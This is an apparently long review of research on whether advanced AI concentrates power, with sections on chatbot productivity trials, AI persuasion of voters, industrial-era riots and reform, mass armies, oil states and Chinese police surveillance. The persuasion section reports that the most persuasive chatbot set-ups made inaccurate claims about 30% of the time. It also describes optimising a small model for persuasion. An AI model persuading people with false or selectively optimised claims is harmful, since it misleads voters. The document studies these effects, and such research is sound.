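Participants with ChatGPT improved mainly by handing the work to it. A third of them said they submitted its first draft unedited, and most of those who edited spent only a few minutes on it. Longer editing didn't raise grades, and people using ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output. An employer could read this as a reason to pay less for such writing, or to stop hiring people to do it. Noy and Zhang think the results could mean either that ChatGPT would displace workers or that it would help them get more done. They also note that the tasks suited a chatbot because the writing required little factual accuracy and no knowledge of a particular company.

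Results like these don't show who gets the money. If a support agent resolves 35% more cases per hour at the same hourly wage, the labour cost of each case falls by 26%. The employer could keep that saving, its customers could get it through lower prices, or the company that sells the AI could take it by charging more.

### Where stronger users pull ahead

Experiments in customer support don't always produce this result. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. AI also disrupted the work of top performers.

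Running a business is a harder test, because nobody gives the owner a well-defined task. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom got an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. In the published version, they find no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But the adviser made entrepreneurs who had been struggling do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups differed in which advice they followed, though they seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice.

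Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a school trial in Sierra Leone in which stronger pupils also gained more. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of 48 maths classes (1,763 pupils) to use Gemini's tutoring mode in some of their lessons. Pupils worked in pairs, and their teachers planned the lessons. After eight weeks of use, the Gemini classes were ahead by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice as large. Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside company to write and run the exams.

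The benefit rose by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of pupils' starting skill. A pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil who started one below gained 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers held some pupils back. The trial widened gaps within classes, but AI tutoring could narrow the gap between countries if pupils in richer ones gain less from it. Google estimates that the average gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.

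The results of these trials may differ largely because only some users had to judge the AI's output. Noy and Zhang's writers could submit the AI's draft unchanged, while the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to tell good advice from bad. Chen and Meng cite a study of consultants that fits this explanation. AI narrowed the gap between consultants on tasks it did well, but on harder tasks the weaker consultants relied on it too much and did worse.

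If this is right, more reliable AI should help weaker users, because they will have fewer mistakes to catch. It would also give employers less reason to pay for human judgement. The writers, entrepreneurs and pupils all used chatbots that drafted, advised or taught. An employer with an agent that can finish a day's work alone may not need any workers, weaker or stronger, for that work.

### Narrower gaps between workers, wider gaps between firms

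Chen and Meng use a model to show how AI could make workers more equal and firms less equal at the same time. In the model, AI adds the same amount to every worker's output on tasks it can do. If one worker produces 10 and another 20, and AI adds 8 to each, they produce 18 and 28. The stronger worker then produces about 1.6 times as much as the weaker one, down from twice as much.

Firms differ in other ways. Some have far more customer data and computing capacity, or are better organised to use AI. Chen and Meng combine these assets into a single quantity, K, and derive:

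profit ∝ K^e

The exponent e measures how strongly profit depends on these assets. When they fit the model to published estimates, e rises from 0.32 before AI to 0.72 after it. They also assume that 1% more profit raises a firm's wages by 0.2%, because workers get part of the gain.

As an illustration, imagine two firms, one with ten times the assets of the other. Each employs one stronger and one weaker worker.

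| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger worker's output compared with the weaker one's | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| Large firm's profit compared with the small firm's | 2.1 times | 5.2 times |
| Extra pay at the large firm for an equally skilled worker | 16% | 39% |

An experiment inside either firm would measure only the change in the first row. The largest change is in profit, which goes to the firms' owners.

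Chen and Meng don't claim to know which effect is stronger overall. In their fitted model, the Gini coefficient rises by only 0.005, but they used that number as one of the targets for fitting the model, so it isn't an independent prediction. The rise can become a fall if firms share a different proportion of their profits with workers.

The gap between firms also depends on how AI reaches the market. If AI becomes a cheap commodity that firms can use without large investments, the exponent falls and the gap narrows. Falling prices and capable open-weight models make this more plausible, as does Firooz and colleagues' finding that the link between AI hiring and market concentration disappeared from 2019 onward. But open models make only the AI itself cheap, so a small shop that rents a computer to run Kimi K3.1 Pro still won't have Amazon's sales records.

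### Changing voters' minds

AI could also affect political power directly, by changing how people vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations lasted only three rounds of messages, and the researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

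On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the first shift was about four times the effect of traditional election advertising. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

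David Rand, a senior author of the study, said about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, and about one in 25 in the United States (Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)). About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

The largest shift came from a test with about 500 people on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People probably had weaker opinions about the measure than about Trump. If so, persuasive AI may be most useful to groups that want something the public has hardly thought about.

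Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues drawn from a list of 707. The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. They estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained.

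Asking the model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it more persuasive than asking it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But about 30% of the claims from the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. False claims don't seem to add to persuasiveness, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model asked to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

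### AI against professional persuaders

Political leaders have long needed people who can win over others. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could replace them, using 18,978 text conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

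The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The advantage might be smaller in speech, because people can't listen that fast.

In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more after talking to AI, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser, than people who had chatted about something unrelated. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

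### Whether persuasion needs the best models

In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but whose later training differed, were 3.5 points apart. These results matter because the owners of the largest models would have a big political advantage if only those models could persuade people well.

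Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. It wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply, and a second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o.

The small model was cheap, but the second was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. Paying participants £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, for nine minutes per conversation would cost about £100,000. A national party could easily afford that, unlike a village campaign group. Open models have since overtaken GPT-4o, so a party could probably now build the whole system without OpenAI.

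Holding large amounts of personal data seems to give little advantage in persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point in every version that Hackenburg and colleagues tried. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. If Argyle and colleagues are right about interaction, AI gives campaigns less of an advantage over leaflets than the other experiments suggest.

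### Getting voters to listen

Many groups could therefore build a persuasive model, but they would also need to get people to talk to it. The 2026 conversations about politics lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Few voters would spend that long unpaid discussing housing policy with a party's chatbot.

The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A campaign would have to reach people shortly before the vote or keep talking to them, and it isn't known whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

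Opponents can use AI too. Suppose voters are evenly split between two candidates, and each voter talks only to the other side's chatbot. If the American results held, Trump supporters would move 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 1.5 points towards Trump, for an average shift of 1.2 points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns contain many competing messages, which these experiments left out.

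The experiments measured opinions, voting intentions and small donations, and a shift in these does not always bring power. A lasting two-point shift could decide a close election, but it would not change who holds office in a safe seat or in a country whose ruler ignores the result.

AI companies can get people's attention more easily because hundreds of millions already talk to their chatbots every week. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer rivals, but the charities would still depend on the AI company's rules unless they ran an open model.

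Users might resist a slant they notice. People are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. That gives a company a reason to appear neutral, but it does little to protect users from a slant they don't notice. People were bad at noticing false claims in the 2026 experiments, where their sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

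## Historical cases: mechanisation, mass armies and oil

Experiments with chatbots last weeks or months, but the claim that advanced AI concentrates power concerns changes over decades. Historical cases cover longer periods, though each tests only one step in the argument. In Britain, early machines replaced workers who had no vote. Railways later made states rely on millions of ordinary soldiers, and in the twentieth century oil gave some governments an income that depended little on their people's work.

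### Sixty years of slow wages

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused England's industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that he was largely right about wages. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose 46%, while the average real wage (pay after allowing for prices) rose only 12%. From 1800 to 1830, the average real wage didn't grow. Over the 60 years after 1840, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%.

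Allen also estimates that workers' share of the country's income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%. Workers didn't get back to 60% until around 1900.

Allen explains both the pause and its end by the supply of capital. The new machines needed factories, housing and canals around them, and capital was scarce, so the return on it rose from about 10% a year to more than 20%. Owners reinvested part of these profits. By the middle of the century the country had enough capital to use the new methods fully, and from then on wages grew along with output. When Allen runs his model without the period's population growth, the pause almost disappears, because investors no longer have to equip so many extra workers.

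### Did workers' share fall at all?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the period is a poor precedent for AI. He first corrects the famous comparison. Allen's own method gives a rise of 39% in output per worker, not 46%, and Allen's own wage index rises 18%, not 12%. Crafts then uses newer estimates of national output, and measures pay in two ways:

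| 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts, using the prices of what workers bought | +38% | +21% |
| Crafts, using the prices of what the economy produced | +38% | +44% |

The last two rows differ because the things Britain made, such as cotton cloth, got cheaper compared with the things workers bought. Suppose a mill sells cloth for £100 and pays £60 in wages. New machines double its output, and the price of cloth halves. The mill still takes in £100 and pays £60 in wages, so the labour share hasn't changed. But if bread costs the same as before, the mill's workers can buy no more of it, even though they make twice as much cloth. Most of the gain has gone to the people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

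The choice of prices has a large effect on the labour share, which Crafts calculates as:

share in a later year = starting share × growth in pay ÷ growth in output per worker

Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1840, output per worker had risen 26%. Pay had risen 34% measured in the prices of what the economy produced, which gives a labour share of about 59%. Measured in the prices of what workers bought, pay had risen only 16%, and the same formula gives about 51%, close to Allen's estimate of 49%. Crafts is right that the calculation should use the same prices for pay and output.

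Allen partly answers this by dividing wages by national income in the money of the day, which avoids the problem. The labour share still falls, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But Crafts also cites later work by Allen, based on tables from the time showing what each social class earned, that puts the share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. On balance, it seems fairly certain that living standards grew slowly, but not that the labour share fell.

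Other historians are more optimistic even about living standards. Gregory Clark's wage series rises 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf rises 35%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. Allen argues that Clark's price index is worse than the standard one in some respects, and that wage growth pauses even when Clark's index is used.

In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but nearly all of that gain came from landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Economic power moved from one rich group to another. AI could similarly move income, for instance from the owners of office buildings to the owners of data centres, which would be a greater concern for landlords than for people worried about democracy.

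Averages also don't show that machines ruined some workers. Britain had 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly pay fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, the same as in 1770. Meanwhile, new kinds of work appeared, and the lower middle class grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

The comparison with AI holds best for the weavers, whose particular skill lost its value while the economy grew. It is weaker for the economy as a whole, partly because early mechanisation was slow. Crafts estimates that steam power added only 0.02% a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest effect, 0.41% a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent.

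The way the pause ended may not carry over to AI either. In Allen's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, so investment eventually raised workers' share of income. If AI pushes the elasticity above 1, the same investment would lower that share. Expecting wages to catch up with AI as they did with steam therefore assumes that the new machines will still need workers.

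### The threshing machine riots

British farm labourers could not vote, but they could resist mechanisation by burning property. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered machines let each worker thresh five times as much, and water-powered ones ten times as much. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began smashing these machines. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, many in the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing.

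In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

Parishes with machines might have had more riots for other reasons, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on lighter soils. Light soil therefore made a machine more likely, and it was not linked to riots before 1830. Comparing parishes by soil, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas a simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

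The higher figure, 6.5 riots per recorded machine, is hard to take literally, since the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably inflated because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. If the newspapers recorded about one machine in nine, the figure would fall to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still a large effect.

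The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns. Caprettini and Voth treat this as suggestive, but it makes sense, because a labourer near Manchester could look for factory work. The link was stronger where landowners had fenced off the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow. AI could leave displaced workers with fewer such alternatives, because a model that does office work in one city can do it in every city.

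The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The labourers may still have slowed mechanisation. An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the spread of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that rioted. The published version's conclusions omit this finding, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

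### Whether the riots won anyone the vote

The riots came at a decisive moment for British democracy. At most 3% of the English population could vote, and growing industrial cities such as Manchester had no members of parliament of their own. The Whigs, who favoured limited reform, took office in November 1830. Their reform bill passed a House of Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

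In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites extend the vote when they fear revolution. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested this by counting the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won there. Nationally, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. They call this about half of the increase, but 5.2 of the 13.7 points is 38%.

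Aidt and Franck find larger effects with their other methods. The riots spread along the roads from the village of Sevenoaks in Kent, so constituencies a few days' walk further away had fewer riots, for reasons that probably had little to do with politics. Using only the differences in riots that this distance predicts, they estimate an effect about five times as large. Places further from Sevenoaks also tend to be further from London, which could matter in itself, but they allow for each constituency's links to the capital. They also find that the riots were unrelated to the results of the 1830 election, held before most of the violence, and that riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no difference.

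Members of parliament reacted differently from voters. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a second study by Aidt and Franck, examines the vote that reform won by 302 to 301. Riots in the countryside had no effect on how members voted. Riots in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. The two results are compatible because most members didn't live in the places they represented, while the voters there could see the fires.

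Aidt and Franck, with other co-authors, found in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

### Concession or better policing

A riot can make voters want to make concessions, but it can also make them want more police. In *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) accept that the riots helped the Whigs and argue that they did so because voters wanted more police. England had almost no professional police in 1830. Landowners kept order themselves, at their own expense, because they feared that the king would use a paid force for his own ends. The Whigs first gave parliament control of all civil spending and then reduced the king's influence over elections. Once taxpayers controlled the money through their representatives, they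 were willing to pay for police, and within a few years every major town had a force.

Some of the evidence fits this account better than it fits fear of revolution. The previous government fell in November 1830, at the height of the riots, partly because members from the worst-hit counties turned against it. The rebels' leader opposed parliamentary reform, so he can hardly have been trying to appease the rioters. Members from counties with more riots were no more likely to talk about disorder in reform debates, and constituencies with more riots did not send more petitions for reform. Only five of the 86 county members are described in their biographies as both fearing revolution and supporting reform.

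The spending figures are less convincing. In 1837 and 1838, towns that had seen riots nearby spent about 35% more per person on their new police than other towns did, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. Some politicians may also have kept their fears to themselves, although Cox and colleagues think members who believed the regime was in danger would have said so.

The displaced labourers do not win political rights in either account. The 1832 Reform Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, and the new voters were mostly householders and tenant farmers with some property. Farm labourers still had no vote. If Aidt and Franck are right, the labourers' violence frightened existing voters into extending the vote to the middle class. If Cox and colleagues are right, the middle class got the vote because the state wanted its taxes, and the riots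 created a need for that revenue. The labourers' threat of disorder and the middle class's economic usefulness therefore both seem to have mattered, but only the middle class gained the vote.

This history weakens the hope that unrest would protect workers whom AI replaces. A government that needed money for automated policing would bargain with whoever could pay for it. In 1832 that meant thousands of householders across the country, but it would mean the owners of a few AI companies if most taxable income came from those companies. But people in today's democracies are in a much stronger position than the labourers of 1830, because they already have the vote and can remove a government that ignores them, as long as elections still work.

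### When states needed millions of soldiers

Soldiers, like workers, can refuse to serve, and a government may need military service even more than labour. The number of soldiers that states needed has changed enormously, and *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) attributes much of the change to technology. Its data cover the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000.

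An army that moves on foot has to take most of its supplies from the land it crosses, which limits its size. Trains could carry far more men and supply them with food and ammunition. Onorato and colleagues find that the spread of railways in the nineteenth century made armies significantly larger. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made mass armies less useful. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, or nearly 9% of its population. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, or 0.4%.

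The study also tests a rival explanation, that the French Revolution created the mass army by turning subjects into citizens who would fight for their nation. It finds little sign that the Revolution was a turning point in how many people states mobilised. If that is right, technology mattered more than political ideals in determining whether states needed their people as soldiers, as people who worry about AI assume.

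Thirteen countries is a small sample, though, and railways spread at the same time as factories, censuses and modern taxation, all of which also help a state raise an army. The older figures are also rough. In their data appendix, Onorato and colleagues interpolate population for missing years and warn that the figures for China may exaggerate the size of its forces.

### What soldiers got in return

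*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines whether mass armies made governments tax the rich more, using top inheritance tax rates in nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000. Rates rose sharply in countries that mobilised large armies for war. Giving more people the vote made little difference, which fits poorly with models in which the poor use their votes to redistribute wealth.

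They attribute the result to ideas about fairness. If the state forces poor men to risk their lives while factory owners profit from military contracts, it is hard to argue against taxing the owners heavily. People at the time called such taxation the "conscription of wealth". The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, fell to 25% by 1925, and reached 94% in 1944.

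A simpler explanation is that governments fighting for survival take money wherever they can find it. The data cover nineteen countries and two centuries but contain less independent evidence than that range implies, because most of the large mobilisations happened in the two world wars. The First World War also brought the Russian Revolution, so some governments may have taxed the rich because they were afraid of communism. In that case, the threat of disorder would again be the cause, and the soldiers' service would be the justification.

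The period since mass armies ended may be more relevant to AI. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973. Its top rate of income tax has since fallen from 70% to 37%, which is consistent with Scheve and Stasavage's argument, though many other things also pushed taxes down. But Americans kept the vote after the army stopped needing so many of them, as did people in the European democracies that ended conscription later. The need for soldiers may have been one reason governments granted political rights, but at least in these countries, the rights outlasted it.

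That is evidence for the view that rights will last, but it is limited because these governments lost only one kind of dependence on their people. They still needed people to work and pay taxes, whereas advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers, workers and officials within the same few decades.

People also remained in charge of precision weapons, and people can refuse orders. In February 1917 the Russian tsar's government ordered the Petrograd garrison to fire on protesters. Many of the soldiers joined the protesters instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A smaller professional army can still refuse. Neither railways nor guided missiles gave any ruler an army of machines that obeyed one person and could not refuse.

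### Oil and democracy

Oil is the nearest thing to an experiment in which a government's income stops depending on its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found some support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spending high, so people have less reason to demand a say; it pays for police and soldiers; and an economy built on oil may not develop the educated, specialised workforce that pushes for democracy elsewhere.

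Comparisons between countries can mislead if oil states were different to begin with. Measuring oil dependence as a share of income can also mislead, because a dictatorship can raise that share by damaging the rest of the economy. Suppose a country earns 10 from oil and 40 from everything else, so that oil is 20% of its income. If a dictator ruins half of the other industries, oil rises to 33% of income although the country sells no more of it.

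Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid these problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed the same countries over time, with data going back to 1800, so they could see what each was like before it found oil. They also compared how oil countries changed with how similar countries without oil did. They found that more dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries less democratic, and in many of their calculations it was associated with slightly more democracy.

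Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They reanalysed the same data and agreed that there may have been no effect before the 1970s, but they found a pronounced one from about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised the industry, just as the price of oil rose sharply, and the money began to reach the rulers.

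An invented example shows how the same history can produce all of these results. Suppose a democracy score runs from 0 to 10:

| Period | Country with oil | Neighbours without oil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 80 years | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Last 20 years | 3 | 7 | 4 |

Comparing countries over the last 20 years shows that oil lowers the democracy score by four points. Looking only at the oil country's own past shows no change, because oil has stopped a transition that would otherwise have happened. Averaging the gap over the whole century gives 0.8 points, which is easy to miss among the other differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo did compare oil countries with their neighbours, so their main tests avoid the problem of looking only at a country's own past. Andersen and Ross's complaint is closer to the averaging problem, since Haber and Menaldo assumed that the effect of oil had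 stayed the same for 200 years.

Andersen and Ross have a good explanation for why the effect should start when it does. But the years since 1980 cover essentially one wave of democratisation, which spread through Latin America and eastern Europe and mostly missed the Middle East. Many of the largest oil producers are in the Middle East, so something else about that region could account for part of the gap. Their claim is also about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, and has much less bearing on whether oil can destroy an existing democracy.

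### Extra money in Brazilian towns

Studies within a single country avoid some of these problems, because every town has the same constitution and courts. In Brazil, the federal government gives municipalities money in steps based on population. A town of 10,189 people is entitled to about a third more than a town of 10,188. In *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini and colleagues compared towns just above and just below each step, which should otherwise be alike. The extra money led to more corruption, as measured by federal audits. It also drew less educated challengers to mayors and improved the mayors' chances of re-election.

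In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (2013), Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied towns that receive oil royalties. These towns reported spending much more on public services. But surveys and official records showed that services, infrastructure and household incomes improved less than they should have with that spending, if at all, which suggests that some of the money went missing.

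These results are more reliable than comparisons between countries, and they show that politicians serve people less well when public money doesn't come from local taxpayers, even in a democracy. But they can't show whether such money turns democracies into dictatorships, because a Brazilian mayor can waste or steal money but has no power to cancel elections or command an army.

### Norway and Venezuela

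Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. Its liberal 1814 constitution, Cox and colleagues note, gave parliament the power to review the king's decrees on policing. All adults could vote by 1913. When companies found large amounts of oil under the North Sea in 1969, Norway already had an elected parliament, working courts and an honest civil service to manage it. The state taxes oil profits at 78% and puts its oil income into a fund. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend only the fund's expected return each year, which they now put at 3% of its value, or about $9,000 per person.

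Having democracy first doesn't guarantee this result. Venezuela had held competitive elections since 1958 when it nationalised its oil in 1976, and it has since become an autocracy. Its institutions were younger and weaker than Norway's, so the two cases suggest that the strength of institutions matters as well as the order of events, though two countries can't establish much more than that.

Most Norwegian adults have jobs, and taxes on their work and spending still pay for a large part of the state, alongside oil revenue. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a great deal of unearned money, but not that it would keep listening to its people if their work lost its value because of AI.

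### How far AI resembles oil

The income from AI goes first to private companies, as oil income mostly did before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy in producing countries during that period, and the harm began when governments took control of the income. Taxing or nationalising AI companies to stop them from becoming too powerful could therefore give a government an income that doesn't depend on its people. Norway's experience suggests that the danger to democracy is smaller where parliament and voters already control government spending than where one leader does.

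Oil is also easier to tax than AI, because nobody can move an oil field. An AI company can more easily shift its profits to another country and, over time, build its data centres elsewhere, so some governments may never collect much from AI. The countries most likely to become rentier states are those that host the leading companies or control the chips, above all the United States and China. In a country that only buys AI from abroad, workers could lose their income without the government gaining any revenue.

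Drago and Laine noted that oil states still need human soldiers and officials. These states can also keep taxing farmers and shopkeepers, whereas if AI replaced most workers, revenue from wage taxes would fall just as the new income from AI arrived.

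## How governments use AI and how they control AI companies

A ruler who wants to depend less on people must replace police officers and informants as well as soldiers. Facial recognition is the best-studied substitute, because Chinese police forces have bought it since at least 2013 and China's finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts. Governments also have power over AI companies, and the US government used it against Anthropic twice in 2026.

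### Unrest and police AI in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

They first tested whether unrest leads security agencies to buy AI. When a prefecture (the level of government below the province) had about 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in one quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter. The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter, so this estimate describes the most restless prefectures better than typical ones.

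A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. To rule out this explanation, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but should have little effect on what the police buy. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, such as thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Using only the unrest that these measures predicted, they found a larger effect, about 1.3 contracts. That estimate depends on a random split of the data, and the median over 100 splits is closer to 0.8.

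It was harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, since police had bought it because of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how different places reacted to similar conditions that favored protest. These conditions led to about 17 extra incidents where the police had an average number of past AI contracts, and about 13 where they had one standard deviation more. AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments.

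This is the most direct evidence that AI strengthens an incumbent, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so police forces that bought a lot of AI may also have become tougher in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked one of these, police hiring, and accounting for it barely changed the result. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

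Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is early evidence for the claim that AI lets states manage with fewer people.

The companies benefited too. In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues think access to police data helped. But companies that won other government contracts in the same places also grew. After adjusting for the size of the company and the contract, the extra gain from a police contract falls from about ten products to four, and could be zero. Beraja and colleagues reply that this adjustment removes part of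 the effect they want to measure, because large contracts are one way the police help companies.

### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

A dictator who can't tell committed opponents from the merely dissatisfied has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance by paying for welfare. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that surveillance removes this need because it lets the police arrest the few people likely to organise a protest. Similarly, the ruler in selectorate theory stops supplying clean water once it becomes cheaper to stay in power without it.

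Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a Chinese police system that links population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, the local police get an alert and can send officers to stop the journey. Some prefectures completed the first phase by 2005 and others later, so Xu could compare changes in spending between them (difference-in-differences). Public security spending rose 3.6% to 11.6% more in counties with the system, depending on the method.

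The police later added street cameras in pilot counties. In those counties, the police arrested about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than in the others, a large rise given the average of only 0.13. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, though it did not fall.

Some of the extra security spending may have been the cost of running the system, but that can't explain the arrests. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police had already caught most dissidents or that people had learned to hide. His results show that repression increased, but he didn't measure whether it made governments more secure.

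Most of this surveillance predates modern AI, but the result matters for Drago and Laine's argument that rulers will neglect people whose work has lost its value. China's government needed its workers throughout these years, yet where it could watch them better, it spent less on them than it otherwise would have. If Xu is right, AI could weaken a government's reasons to look after people long before it replaces their labour.

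### Cameras with and without recognition

Cameras alone seem to do much less to prevent protests. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in Chinese cities and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. In the most heavily monitored spots, cameras did reduce protests within 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

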